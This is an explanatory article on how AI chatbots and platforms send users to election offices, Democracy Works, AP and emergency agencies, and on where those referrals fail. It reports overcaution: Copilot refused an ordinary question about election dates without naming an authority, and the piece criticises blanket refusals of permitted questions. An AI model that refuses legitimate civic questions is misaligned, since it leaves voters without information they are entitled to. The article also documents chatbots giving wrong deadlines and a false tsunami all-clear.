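# Redirecting AI users to official and other authoritative sources during elections and disasters

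## What redirecting is and how it came into AI products

Chatbots, search engines and video platforms answer most questions with material they hold or can find. On some subjects, including elections and disasters, they also send users to an outside source or show that source's information beside their own. Any design that does this is a redirect. The source is often official, meaning a public body with legal responsibility for the matter, such as a state election office or an emergency management agency. It can also be a private organisation that many people treat as authoritative, such as the Associated Press on election night.

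Redirects are meant for questions like a voter's "Where do I vote?" or a coastal resident's "Do I have to evacuate?" Someone in the right county office could answer either in a minute. A language model working alone is likely to answer both badly, for reasons that have little to do with its capability.

Part of the trouble is that a language model's information can be out of date. The model produces text from patterns in a large body of writing, which its developer stops collecting at a date called the knowledge cutoff. When France called a snap election in the summer of 2024, the model behind Anthropic's chatbot Claude had training data only through April and could not give the new dates, according to Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024). Anthropic responded by stating the cutoff date in the model's standing instructions and in an on-screen notice.

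AI products can have as much trouble with place as with time. In ABC News' *Should you ask AI about voting?* (2026), Kris Warner, West Virginia's secretary of state, gave the example of a voter in Harrison County who asks about local voting without naming the state, when seven other states also have a Harrison County. Even if the AI identifies the right county, the answer can change on election day, because an emergency may force officials to move a polling place or extend its hours. Democracy Works (2026), a nonprofit that supplies voting data, lists such changes among the updates it passes on.

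The evacuation question is even harder to answer. In the United States, state and local governments make the decision, and most evacuations happen with little or no federal help, according to the Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Federal Evacuation Support Annex* (2025). Rhode Island's *How Evacuation Decisions Are Made* says that local officials decide after conference calls with the state and the National Weather Service. They consider, among other things, whether people in storm surge zones can leave before winds reach 39 mph. The correct answer therefore depends on the resident's zone and the time. The terms also change. A "voluntary" evacuation warns residents of a threat but leaves the choice to them, while a "mandatory" one requires them to go. WUSF (2022), a Florida public radio station, reported that many emergency managers were abandoning both words because the public found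 them confusing. A model trained on older text might explain a distinction that the county no longer uses.

Many chatbots can now search the web. The system sends a query to a search engine, receives pages, and uses them to write its answer, usually with links. This lets the chatbot use information published after its training cutoff, but only if it searches. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes tests in which two Claude models searched the web for 92% and 95% of more than 600 prompts about the US midterms.

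However, access to current material does not guarantee a correct answer. On July 29, 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast led authorities around the ocean to issue tsunami warnings. Grok, the chatbot built into the social media site X, told users that the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had cancelled Hawaii's warning at 3:23 p.m. The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025) reports that the warning went out at 2:43 p.m. and stayed in force until after 10:30 p.m. Four minutes after one such false all-clear, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way. Users complained of similar errors in Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that often appear above search results. Beaty (2025), in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that*, adds that AI-generated videos of enormous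 waves were drawing millions of views during the same hours. The tsunami passed without major damage. Grok's knowledge cutoff cannot explain its mistake, because it had current material about the warning.

### The organisations at the other end

Voting information in the United States starts with state and local election offices. The country has about 10,000 election jurisdictions, and each publishes information in its own way, according to Democracy Works' *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* (2026). Intermediaries exist because this information is scattered.

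The National Association of Secretaries of State is a nonpartisan professional body for the officials who oversee elections in most states. Its website, CanIVote.org, holds very little information itself. Visitors choose a category, such as registration status, polling place or valid forms of ID, and the site links to the relevant state pages. The association's *Can I Vote* page says that state election officials created the site and that it captures no information. A voter who follows a chatbot's link to CanIVote.org must still find the answer on the state's own site.

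The nonprofit Democracy Works runs TurboVote, a public tool that helps visitors register, sends election reminders and shows a sample ballot. It also provides the same data to technology companies through an interface, described on its *Elections API* page, that lets their software request the data directly. In 2024 it published more than 300,000 voting and ballot drop-off locations. According to Democracy Works' *Our Research*, staff collect data by reading official websites and by calling or emailing election officials. Where officials have not yet confirmed a date, staff calculate it from state law. Lists of candidates and ballot measures come from Ballotpedia, another nonprofit. The data then go through two rounds of checks.

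This is a careful compilation, not an official source, and in a few places Democracy Works relies on its own reading of a statute instead of an official's answer. It usually researches elections only in jurisdictions of at least 5,000 voters (its announcements say 5,000 people), so it may well not cover a village council race.

The usual outside source for results is the Associated Press (AP), a news agency that has counted votes and declared winners since 1848. Easton's *Why does AP call US elections?* explains that AP took on this role because elections are run by state and local governments, and no federal body counts the vote or shares the results. Meir's *How does AP count the vote?* says AP planned on about 4,000 vote count reporters for the 2024 general election. PBS's *How and why the AP declares winners on election night* reports that they collect totals from county and precinct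 officials and send them in by phone or electronically, and that AP also takes figures from official websites and makes as many as 21,000 updates an hour. A reader who follows a link to AP gets a fast national tally in one format. The numbers come from officials, but AP's declaration of a winner has no legal force, and election authorities certify the result later.

Emergency information is more confusing because the agency that makes a decision is often not the one the public knows best. The National Weather Service issues severe weather warnings, and state and local officials order evacuations. FEMA runs the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System, which distributes alerts. The Congressional Research Service's *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)* (2026) describes the process. A local official writes one message in approved software, and the system authenticates the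 sender, checks the format, and sends the message at once to broadcasters, mobile networks, weather radio and internet services. More than 1,600 federal, state, local, tribal and territorial authorities can send such alerts, according to FEMA's *Alerting Authorities*. A chatbot that gives the coastal resident a link to FEMA is therefore pointing to the agency that distributes the message, and the resident still needs instructions from the county.

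### From search alerts to chatbots

Redirects are older than chatbots. In 2017 Google introduced SOS Alerts, notices in Search and Maps that bring together information during a crisis. A person who searches for the incident or the place may see maps, news stories and, where Google has them, emergency phone numbers, official websites and translations of useful phrases. People near the affected area may also get a notification on their phones. Google's *Helping people in a crisis* lists the Red Cross, FEMA and the Philippine weather agency among the organisations Google worked with to develop its crisis products. Google put the material at the top of the page for users to read and did not write an answer itself.

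YouTube, which Google owns, followed in July 2018 with information panels that show third-party text and links above search results or under a video. The first panels used text from Wikipedia and Encyclopædia Britannica and covered a few historical and scientific topics that had long attracted misinformation, such as the moon landing and the Oklahoma City bombing. For breaking news, YouTube promised previews of newspaper articles, reasoning that reporters can write a reliable article sooner than they can make a reliable video. By 2020, it was also linking to the World Health Organization, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and local health authorities. Unlike an encyclopedia, which relies on its reputation for accuracy, a health authority has a legal role in the emergency it describes.

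Chatbots began redirecting users in 2024, the first big election year after they became widely available. In January OpenAI (2024) announced that ChatGPT would send people with procedural questions about voting to CanIVote.org. Google was restricting which election questions its chatbot would answer. That same month the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the newsroom Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study, had more than 40 election officials and other experts put 26 voters' questions to five models. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) reports that 51% of the 130 answers were judged inaccurate by a majority of raters. When asked where to vote in a North Philadelphia zip code, Google's Gemini replied that no such voting precinct existed. OpenAI's GPT-4 did best, with about one answer in five wrong, and it handled questions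 about polling places well by linking to official pages instead of listing locations. None of its answers mentioned CanIVote.org. But the testers had used the models through the interfaces meant for software developers, where the companies' referrals did not necessarily appear, and Meta called the results "meaningless" for that reason. This limits what the test can show about the consumer products, but it still gives a fair picture, from a small sample, of how the models of that time answered voters' questions without the companies' redirects.

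OpenAI counted roughly 1 million ChatGPT responses that pointed to CanIVote.org in the month before the November election. On Election Day and the day after, it counted around 2 million responses that told people asking for results to check news sources such as AP and Reuters. OpenAI did not publish how many people followed these referrals, or how many similar questions were answered without one. Anthropic used a pop-up that offered to send Claude's users to TurboVote, and it pointed users outside the US to bodies such as the UK Electoral Commission. Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) says the company did this because it did not train its models often enough to provide real-time information about elections.

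Since then, AI products have begun to include information from outside sources directly. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes Democracy Works data and live AP counts within ChatGPT, and Democracy Works' *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Google's search and AI products. Google has also loosened its earlier restriction, and Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, found that Gemini was answering election questions again. In the first elections of the chatbot era, Democracy Works warned that putting generative AI anywhere people might look for voting guidance "risks disenfranchising voters", but it now supplies data for that use. The models have improved too, though a 2026 test by the States United Democracy Center, a US pro-democracy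 organisation, found that ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to their state's election website less than half the time.

### A principle or a special measure

The reason Anthropic gave in 2024 does not explain why its pop-up was for elections in particular. If infrequent training makes a model unreliable on polling places, it also makes the model unreliable on school enrolment deadlines, changes to benefit rules and notices to boil tap water. The reason should also have become somewhat weaker once chatbots could search, but Anthropic kept its banner for the 2026 midterms.

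A defensible principle might explain this. On some matters, the official body's decision determines the correct answer. The election office decides where people vote, and an evacuation order takes effect because an authorized official issued it. A mistake may also be impossible to correct, as when a voter misses a deadline. When both conditions hold, it seems reasonable to send people to the official source even if the chatbot is usually right. But a company that took this principle seriously would apply it well beyond elections and hurricanes, for instance to court dates and food recalls.

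The less flattering explanation is that companies redirect election questions because politicians are watching them. Elections make up little of chatbot use but get a great deal of political attention. Anthropic put them at under 0.5% of Claude's use in 2024, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the US vote. Bernard notes that Senator Mark Warner wrote to technology companies about their election measures before the 2024 elections and again in March 2026. A company worried about its critics would put its first banner on elections. On this account the redirect is a carve-out, an exception for named subjects that does not follow from any rule the company applies to similar cases.

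Both explanations can be true of the same banner, so the banner alone can't show which matters more. Obscure cases are probably more informative, because an official body has the same power to decide and a wrong answer does the same kind of damage, but senators aren't pressing companies to act. The principle is also harder to apply than the banner. Pointing a voter to the county's website commits a chatbot to little, whereas deferring to the county means accepting its word over the chatbot's own assessment, and a rule about whom to rely on has to cover cases where the county's page is out of date.

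## Four ways a chatbot can hand a voter to an outside source

Suppose a voter in Kalamazoo, Michigan, asks a chatbot "Where do I vote tomorrow?" on November 2, 2026, the day before the midterms. A burst pipe has closed the voter's usual polling place, a school, and the city clerk has just moved voting to a library. The model's training data can't contain the change. A company that wants to get the voter to the library can choose from four designs.

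A company can have its chatbot refuse a voter's question and refer the voter elsewhere. It can let the chatbot answer and show a referral banner, a fixed notice with a link, beside the answer. It can have the chatbot search the web and include links to official pages in its answer. Or it can use data integration, which puts an outside body's records inside the product so the voter doesn't have to leave. These methods differ mainly in who writes the words on the screen, which largely determines who can correct them before the polls open. In the table, blame means ordinary responsibility for a mistake, not legal liability.

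| Design | Who wrote what the voter reads | Who can correct it | Who is to blame for an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal and referral | Company staff, or a model trained to decline | The company for the referral; the outside body for its own site | The company for a useless referral; the outside body for its own information |
| Referral banner | The model for the answer; company staff for the banner | The company for both, though the banner is much easier to change | The company for the answer; the outside body for the page behind the banner |
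| Links in the answer | The model | The company for the answer; each site's owner for the linked page | The company, unless the linked page was itself wrong |
| Data integration | The election office or data supplier for the facts; the model or company staff for the words around them | The election office, then the supplier, then the company | Whichever of the three made the mistake, though the voter may notice only the company |

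Prem and Kshirsagar (2026) divide the field differently in *AI Election Policy*, which surveyed the companies' policies in October without testing them. Its categories are integrating facts from a trusted source, answering in neutral terms, redirecting, and refusing, "sometimes with a banner". A banner should be a separate category, because it can also accompany a full answer. A company can also use different designs for different questions. Democracy Works' *A New Resource for AI Developers* describes a manual that sorts questions into those a chatbot should answer from supplied data, those it should refer elsewhere and those it should decline.

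### Refusing and referring elsewhere

A chatbot refuses when it detects an election question and withholds its usual answer. The user sees a short apology, sometimes with a link or a suggestion of where to look. Google and Microsoft both used this design in 2024. CBS News asked Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini practical questions about voting in four battleground states, and neither answered any of them (*ChatGPT gave incorrect answers to questions about how to vote*). The chatbots replied that they "can't respond to this topic" or were "still learning". Microsoft said it might redirect some election prompts to search.

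How much the voter loses depends on the referral. In February 2025 an editor at the technology site Windows Central asked Copilot about the next French elections. Copilot declined to answer and suggested local election authorities. The replies printed in Windows Central's *Is Copilot AI censored?* didn't include an authority's name or a link. The Kalamazoo voter would learn almost nothing from a reply like that. Copilot would help far more if it declined to answer but opened Michigan's polling place lookup, because the clerk's correction would then reach the voter without anyone at Microsoft having to act.

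Critics object that refusing withholds help from people who asked for it. Windows Central called Copilot's behaviour censorship and noted that ChatGPT had answered the same question in detail, with a caution that the dates might change. AI companies now share some of this view. Bernard points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both count refusals to discuss certain political topics against a model when they measure political bias. Anthropic also pairs 300 harmful election requests with 300 legitimate ones in its policy tests, and a model loses marks for helping with a harmful request or declining a legitimate one.

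Bernard doubts that refusal is a symptom of bias, and he seems right about polling places, since a chatbot that won't tell anyone where to vote favours neither party. It would be biased if it refused unevenly, say by discussing one party's candidates and not the other's. The more serious complaint is that a blanket refusal, meant to avoid errors on polling places, also withholds explanations of registration and voter ID that the model might well get right.

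A company has good reason to have its chatbot refuse polling place questions and refer voters elsewhere if it lacks access to address lookup data, but much less reason if it has access. States United's *AI and Elections* goes further, arguing that no AI platform can match a voter's address to precinct maps in real time, so the only responsible answer is to send the voter to the state's lookup tool. The paper uses this to explain why ChatGPT referred people to state sites far more often on polling places than on other questions. The claim is too strong, because Democracy Works reports that its online tool handled about 1.7 million unique address lookups in 2024.

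Chatbots can also refuse a question at first and then answer it. In NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), reporters asked five chatbots to recommend candidates in New York races. All five declined at first. When the reporters added that the user was in a hurry, Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI produced lists of candidates, but Gemini did not. Tim Chambers, whose firm tests chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), calls these "leaky refusals". NPR didn't test questions about polling places, but any refusal that depends on the model's judgement probably has the same weakness, whereas a user can't argue with software that blocks a question before the model receives it.

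### A banner beside the answer

Anthropic chose a banner for the midterms. When someone using Claude.ai asks about voter registration, polling locations, election dates or ballot information, the app displays a notice with a link to TurboVote, Democracy Works' public voting tool. Claude still answers the question, usually after a web search, so the Kalamazoo voter would see both Claude's answer and the link. Anthropic planned a similar banner for Brazil's elections.

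Claude's answer and the source it links to may disagree. If Claude has found an old list of polling places, it may name a school, while TurboVote shows the library that replaced it because Democracy Works has learned of the change. The voter will discover the contradiction only by clicking the link, and a confident answer removes the main reason to click. NPR saw Claude give such an answer when asked when the election was in Michigan's 4th congressional district and how to vote. The deadlines it gave for registering online and by mail were later than the real ones, and a voter couldn't have told that from the answer alone. According to Bernard, Anthropic's sample banner warns that the chatbot's information may be outdated, but the same warning would appear beside a correct answer, so it can't help the voter tell which answers to doubt.

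Democracy Works cites research showing that people are very unlikely to click source links after reading an AI summary in search results. That research doesn't cover banners, and Democracy Works stands to benefit from the finding because it supplies the data that would make the click unnecessary. Still, banners probably have the same problem, at least to some degree.

The best reply is that the banner doesn't depend on the answer. The link to TurboVote is just as good if Claude fails to search, finds the wrong page or misreads the right one. Anthropic's staff can change the banner for every user without retraining a model, and Democracy Works can correct the page behind it without asking Anthropic. TurboVote's state and local guides identify the source of their data and explain how to report a mistake, according to Democracy Works' *Protecting Voters in the Era of Generative AI*. A banner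 therefore helps a voter who is already unsure much more than one who believes the answer.

In 2024 CBS News found that ChatGPT often advised users to consult official information but did not always show its banner for CanIVote.org. Some of its answers were badly wrong. It told one questioner that a North Carolina mail ballot could arrive up to three days after election day if it was postmarked in time. The ballot actually had to arrive by 7:30 p.m. on election day, so a voter who followed the advice could have lost their vote.

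### The same model without the app

A banner is part of the app. Other companies can use the same model through a developer interface, usually called an API, which lets their software send text to the model and receive text back. A newspaper that built a voter guide on Claude this way would receive Claude's text but not the Claude.ai interface or its banner, though it could design a banner of its own.

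Some of the model's behaviour also depends on the app. On Claude.ai, Anthropic adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions for every conversation, which includes explicit directions on political neutrality. Web search also has to be switched on. A developer who supplies different instructions and leaves search off may get rather different answers from the same model.

The use of the API became a point of dispute in the 2026 tests. Michael Aciman, a spokesperson for Anthropic, told NPR that some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active because IFPG had done part of its research through the API. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's API and web responses in a separate internal study and found them comparable. Both statements could be true, because the written answers could be equally accurate in both places while only web users also saw a link to TurboVote. If the answers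 are comparable, API tests can fairly measure Claude's accuracy, but a study of whether voters receive a referral has to check what the web version shows them.

The AI Democracy Projects' test in early 2024 had the same limit, although Claude's app did not yet have a banner. AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* reported that Anthropic was still weeks away from introducing its measure to provide accurate voting information.

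A company can put a redirect in the interface, the system prompt or the model's training, and this choice determines which users get it. A redirect trained into the model also reaches people using products that other developers build on it, such as a newspaper's voter guide, but the company can't easily retrain the model whenever a polling place moves. A banner or system prompt is easy to change but reaches only the people using that app, so users of other products depend on those products' developers to add a redirect. For products that cannot yet take in live data, Democracy Works' *Integrating Election Data into Generative AI Tools* recommends that developers link directly to TurboVote.

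### Links in the text of the answer

Here the model decides whether to search, which pages to rely on and which to link to. If it finds the clerk's notice from that morning, it can name the correct polling place for the Kalamazoo voter, the library, and link to the notice. But if it finds the city's list of polling places from the August primary instead, it may name the school and link to a real official page as the source for this wrong answer. The clerk can take down the old list, but can't correct the answer or know that a voter has received it.

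The search rates that Anthropic reported, 92% for Opus 4.7 and 95% for Sonnet 4.6, are evidence only about the first of these decisions, whether to search. The prompts covered candidates, voting procedures, polling, dates and key races. Anthropic's conclusion that users asking about the midterms "are consistently routed to up-to-date information" goes further than the test showed, because the models did not search on the other 8% and 5% of prompts, and a search can return a campaign website or last year's calendar instead of the clerk's notice.

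Both the links and the text of a chatbot's answer vary from one attempt to the next, so the usual objection to relying on links applies to the text too. Days after its first attempt, CBS News asked ChatGPT the North Carolina question again on three devices. It got the right deadline on a computer and one phone, and the wrong one on another phone.

Sometimes a company replaces the written answer with a list of links. Google did this with its AI Overviews in early 2026, while States United was testing them. In late January the summaries averaged about 225 words and 3.7 links. Around February 2, Google began replacing many of them with a nine-word line and a list averaging 9.6 links. The summaries returned on a few days later that month, then disappeared again. Spot checks suggested that questions on other subjects still received summaries. In these lists, voters got more links than before but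 no text explaining which one led to the state election office.

NPR reports that campaigns now write material specifically for chatbots to find in search results and repeat. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a policy institute that works on elections, warned that an answer about a candidate may reflect "who worked hardest to get into it". This is less of a worry for polling places, because campaigns have little reason to slant that information. A more likely problem there is missing information from the election office. Democracy Works' *AI and Our Elections Trust Problem* (2026) describes "data voids" where a jurisdiction posts no good information in a form that software can read, which leaves room for false or irrelevant pages. For example, a search would not find the move if the Kalamazoo clerk announced it only on a sheet of paper taped to the school door.

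Links cover far more elections than any supplier's database. Democracy Works' data covers only the United States and generally leaves out the smallest jurisdictions. OpenAI still relies on web search with source links for most of the world's elections. Links also let the reader see where a claim came from, which matters most when the answer is unexpected. Developers can reduce the variation by following Democracy Works' advice to link to state election sites and to test that each source is relevant, authoritative and real.

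A company can also choose the link in advance. Prem and Kshirsagar report that, since 2024, Grok has started its answers to election questions with a link to a voting site. Their post gives the site as Vote.gov in one place and Vote.org in another. The federal government runs Vote.gov and a private nonprofit runs Vote.org, so only Vote.gov is an official source. Either link would be more consistent than search results, but it wouldn't take the Kalamazoo voter straight to the library's address.

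### Data inside the product

OpenAI relied mainly on a link in 2024 and moved to data integration for 2026. On October 20, two weeks before the election, it announced that Democracy Works' data was available in ChatGPT in the United States, in multiple languages. The data covers registration, deadlines, voting locations and other requirements, with links to official sources. After polls close in US and Brazilian elections, ChatGPT also shows vote counts from the Associated Press (AP). OpenAI added that election officials "remain the authority on voting rules and certified results", so it was not presenting the AP count as official.

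In 2024, Google restricted Gemini's election answers and sent users to information from Democracy Works. When Bernard found Gemini answering election questions again in June 2026, AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search, was answering them too, but the default search page still left out AI content. Richardson (2026), in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, announced on September 9 that Google was adding polling locations, deadlines and other data from state and local governments and Democracy Works to Search, including AI Mode and AI Overviews, and to the Gemini app. AP would supply live results. Democracy Works wrote the same day that its information would reach the Gemini app "soon", so the app seems to have been getting it later than Search.

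Prem and Kshirsagar describe Google's approach as mainly redirecting people to outside sources rather than integrating facts, but Richardson's announcement reads more like integration, at least for election logistics. A product can do both, by showing the library's address and linking to the clerk's page underneath.

With integration, the Kalamazoo clerk's decision has to pass through several organisations before it reaches the voter. Election offices in more than 40 states share polling locations through the Voting Information Project, a programme that Democracy Works runs with them. Democracy Works makes the records available through its API. When the voter asks where to vote, the chatbot's software needs the voter's location to request the matching record, which it then displays. If every organisation has passed on the change by then, the voter sees the library.

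Democracy Works gives developers rules for the last part of this chain. They should ask for at least the user's state before answering almost any election question, because many rules differ by state. They should request live data and avoid keeping copies for long, since a copy saved on Friday would send the Kalamazoo voter to the closed school. They should also not let the model paraphrase or summarise the records, because a small change of wording can turn a deadline for arrival into a deadline for posting, as the North Carolina answer shows. But Democracy Works also advises against showing raw data without context, so the model will probably still write some of the text around the facts.

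One objection is that integration hides the source. A voter who sees a library's address in ChatGPT may never learn that a clerk chose the library or that Democracy Works recorded it. The companies and their supplier, Democracy Works, have tried to address this with citations. OpenAI includes official links. Democracy Works' *Preventing Mis- and Disinformation* says the organization's citations carry time stamps showing the last update. Democracy Works also says its API returns a link to a page where voters can review the source and report problems.

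These measures are useful, but the argument for integration suggests that few voters will use them. Democracy Works wants the facts inside the product because people seldom click source links, and if that is right, they will seldom click these links either. The citations will mostly help journalists, election officials and unusually careful voters, who may then report mistakes on everyone else's behalf. Integration still seems worthwhile for polling places, because the Kalamazoo voter needs the address more than its source and would be worse off with only a citation they didn't open.

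### One supplier behind several products

The banner in Claude, the voting data in ChatGPT and much of the voting data in Google's products all rely on Democracy Works. It also lists Meta and TikTok as partners, and says it is the only organisation providing comprehensive, nonpartisan election data at this scale. States United's *What Voters Deserve From AI* (2026) says, in its introduction to an interview with Democracy Works' chief executive, Luis Lozada, that the Democracy Works API would supply the largest AI platforms during the midterms.

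This makes it harder for a voter to get a second opinion. Someone who doubts ChatGPT's answer might try Google, or follow the banner in Claude, and find the same address each time, but all three may be showing the same record. The supplier's own research has a similar overlap. Democracy Works lists Google's Civic Information API, a free service for developers, among the third-party tools it relies on, but it also says that the API's voting locations include data from the Voting Information Project. A match between Democracy Works' data and Google's is therefore weak evidence that a location is right. A mistake that enters the data early enough could reach every product at once.

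A shared supplier also gives critics a single target. Stoll, in *AI Giants Turn To George Soros-Funded Nonprofit For Election Information*, objects to Democracy Works' liberal donors and its support for expanded mail voting. Stoll does not identify a wrong date or polling place, and singles out only one passage from the group's voter information, which mentions impeachment trials in a description of what senators do. The Constitution does give the Senate that job, so the criticism of the data is weak. But a voter persuaded by it would have reason to distrust Claude's banner, ChatGPT's voting data and Google's at the same time.

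The case for relying on Democracy Works starts with the fact that no single official source covers the whole country. Democracy Works' *Building Trust in Elections Data* gives this as the reason the organization compiles its own data. Without a shared supplier, each AI company would have to gather the information itself or rely on web search. Three databases built in a rush would probably contain more errors than one built carefully, even if each had different errors.

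A shared supplier also makes corrections easier. The Kalamazoo clerk dealing with a burst pipe should not have to contact OpenAI, Google and Anthropic separately. Democracy Works argues that its service spares election offices from building a separate connection to every technology company. This argument is persuasive for ordinary mistakes that somebody notices, but less so if the supplier's system fails on election day or if a mistake goes unnoticed because every product gives the same answer. The obvious safeguard is to keep a link to the state or local election office next to the data. Democracy Works itself tells developers to acknowledge state offices as the most up-to-date source.

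### The companies without a published plan

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each described in advance how their AI products would handle the midterms. Microsoft and SpaceX, which now owns Grok, had published no such policy by November 2, and Meta's midterm policy did not mention its Meta AI chatbot, according to NPR.

Microsoft had evidently ended Copilot's blanket refusal of early 2025 by October, when IFPG's tests included Copilot's answers to questions about voting. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's responses to election questions and was still testing them. It did not publish which questions should produce an answer, a link or a refusal.

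Prem and Kshirsagar report that Meta directs people who search for election information on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp to government websites, but they found no equivalent commitment for Meta AI. X's September 2025 election policy addresses misleading posts through labels and user-written notes. Prem and Kshirsagar could not tell whether it applies to Grok's output.

Perplexity, an AI search company, went further than the other smaller firms in 2024 by building an election hub from AP and Democracy Works data. The hub drew 4 million page views in two days, according to Democracy Works. Bernard found it inactive in June 2026.

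Outsiders can test a redirect against a published plan, though the plan doesn't guarantee that the redirect will work. For example, a researcher can report a fault if Claude answers a polling place question on Claude.ai and no banner appears. But if Copilot gives the same answer without a link, the researcher can't tell whether a safeguard failed or Microsoft never built one.

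## What sets off a redirect

A redirect's trigger is the condition that makes it appear, and companies use three kinds. A query trigger depends on what the user asks. To show a banner for questions about polling places, for example, a company needs software that recognises such questions, either by looking for certain words or by trying to work out what the user wants. A topic trigger depends on a standing list of subjects, such as vaccines or the moon landing, and works the same way whatever the user wants to know about them. An event trigger depends on something happening in the world. Once a person or a computer system determines that a crisis has begun, the redirect appears to people who are near the crisis or search for it.

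When a river is rising near a small town, a query trigger can help a resident who types "flood evacuation route". A topic trigger would show that resident the same flood link it shows during a drought. An event trigger can notify residents who haven't asked anything, but only if someone has decided that the flood is important enough.

### Words in the question

A user's query triggers Claude's election banner. Query triggers suit elections quite well because voters ask much the same questions every time and a company can prepare months ahead. But they can miss unusually worded questions, such as "Do I need my driver's license on Tuesday?", which may be about voter ID but doesn't mention voting. They can also activate unnecessarily and show a polling place link to a student who asks how people registered to vote in 1890.

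How much a trigger's mistakes matter depends on what it sets off. An unnecessary banner barely inconveniences a user, while a missing one could leave a voter relying on a wrong deadline, so it makes sense to show a banner even when it may not be needed. An unnecessary refusal is more serious because it withholds an answer from someone. A company that uses the same trigger for both will probably show too few banners or refuse too many questions.

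Matching is harder in conversations because a voter who has asked about a polling place may then write only "What time does it close?" A voting link could stay on screen after the first question triggers it. Health Tech World's *Google quietly updates Gemini’s crisis response as lawsuits mount* (2026) reports that Gemini does this with a card of hotline options, which appears when a conversation suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm and stays visible for the rest of the conversation.

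In a disaster, people may not know which words to use. Google's *SOS Alerts FAQs* tells users who can't find an alert that their search may be too broad and they should try naming both the type of disaster and the affected area. This advice works for someone following the news but is less useful to a person who smells smoke and doesn't yet know where the fire is.

### A standing list of subjects

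YouTube's information panels are a well-documented example of topic triggers. YouTube chooses the topics in advance, and its *Topical context in information panel* says the panels appear regardless of the opinions in a video. A film claiming that NASA faked the moon landing therefore gets the same panel as a NASA documentary.

This rule saves YouTube from judging every video, which would be slow and would start arguments with the people who made them. But the panel gives viewers no information about the video they are watching. The fact-checking organisation Science Feedback suspects that viewers come to ignore the panels, though its study, *Use of information panels on YouTube videos containing misinformation*, didn't measure how viewers react. The rule seems right for voting information, since a person watching an accurate video about mail ballots needs the deadline as much as a person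 watching a misleading one.

Some of YouTube's other panels have different triggers. YouTube has explained that a fact-check panel can appear only if a relevant fact-check exists, and that panels on developing news depend on signals from Google News. According to YouTube's *Information panel providing publisher context*, another panel can appear under a video because the news publisher that owns the channel receives government or public money, whatever the video is about.

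Two audits from 2023 tested how well the system worked. In one, *YouTube and Conspiracy Theories*, Godinez and Mustafaraj (2024) asked 309 people in the United States what they would type to look up conspiracy theories, and got 620 different queries. On 16 dates between March and July, they ran all the queries at the same time from computers in 14 US locations, without logging in. Of the 138,880 pages of results, 16.63% had a panel.

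That figure is not a failure rate, because many of the queries were about subjects for which YouTube may never have made a panel. It is more informative to look only at topics where at least one query brought up a panel with background text. For those topics, 33.6% of the pages had one. The researchers sorted the queries into topics by hand, so this number depends partly on how broadly they defined each topic. Some individual cases are still hard to excuse. The query "jfk assassination" brought up a panel from Encyclopædia Britannica, but "who shot john f. kennedy?" and "government killed jfk" did not. The query "deep state" produced panels linking to news stories on two dates when it was entered with quotation marks, but never produced any without them.

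Nearly every panel seemed to appear only when the query contained a matching word, but a matching word didn't always bring one up. For 22 queries, a panel appeared on only about half of the pages. No query about election fraud, such as "stolen election", brought up a background panel.

The date of the search made more difference than the place. The September 11 attacks had no background panel in the searches from March to July. When Godinez and Mustafaraj searched again on October 30 and November 7, Britannica's article on the attacks had appeared, and 26 queries about them that had previously produced no panel now produced one. The researchers wonder whether YouTube added it after Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, because people were comparing the two attacks. The timing fits, but they ran no searches between July 23 and October 30, so YouTube could just as well have added the panel for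 the September anniversary.

In October 2023, Science Feedback looked for panels under 940 YouTube videos that professional fact-checkers had found to contain misinformation and that were still online. Only 350 (37%) had a panel, and those videos accounted for 15% of the views. An analyst then randomly sampled 100 single-topic videos in English or French that had no panel, and found that YouTube already had a suitable panel for 26 of them.

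If that sample is typical, about 150 of the 590 videos without a panel should have had one, and YouTube's software missed roughly three in ten of the videos for which it had a relevant panel. The analyst found no match for the other 74 videos in the sample, which suggests a larger problem with YouTube's list of subjects. Three panels, on COVID-19, its vaccines and climate change, made up 96% of those in the study, and better matching can't help with a subject that isn't on the list. A few more of the 74 may have had a match, because the analyst considered only panels that had turned up in the study.

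Language affects coverage as well. Jurg, Romano and colleagues (2024), in *Youtube’s safety*, tested 12 topic panels and four channel labels, such as the one for licensed doctors, in all 83 languages that YouTube supports. Only US English had all 16 panels and labels. People who set YouTube to Spanish could get every topic panel, while those who set it to Catalan, Basque or Galician got none. Many African and South Asian languages had none either. The report, for the research group AI Forensics, has a 2024 copyright notice but uses data from 2025.

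The user's country also affected whether a panel appeared, sometimes in unexpected ways. The panel on the September 11 attacks appeared in Danish on a computer in Belgium, but disappeared when the researchers routed the connection through Denmark. A panel on the Armenian genocide appeared in Turkish outside Turkey but not inside it. Political caution might explain the Turkish case but would hardly explain why the September 11 panel also disappeared in France, Poland and Sweden. Godinez and Mustafaraj probably saw little effect of location because all their computers were in one country.

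A topic trigger can also put a panel where it doesn't belong. On April 15, 2019, YouTube showed a Britannica text about the September 11 attacks under live broadcasts of the Notre-Dame cathedral fire in Paris. BuzzFeed News found it on at least three livestreams from major news outlets. Viewers could easily have taken it as a hint that the fire was terrorism.

Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube's software had labelled the smoke as footage from 2001. That is plausible, but YouTube said only that an algorithm triggers the panels and sometimes makes "the wrong call", and BuzzFeed News called the cause unclear. The panels came down one by one after several minutes, and YouTube disabled them for all livestreams of the fire. People had to intervene because the software could not detect that this was a new event.

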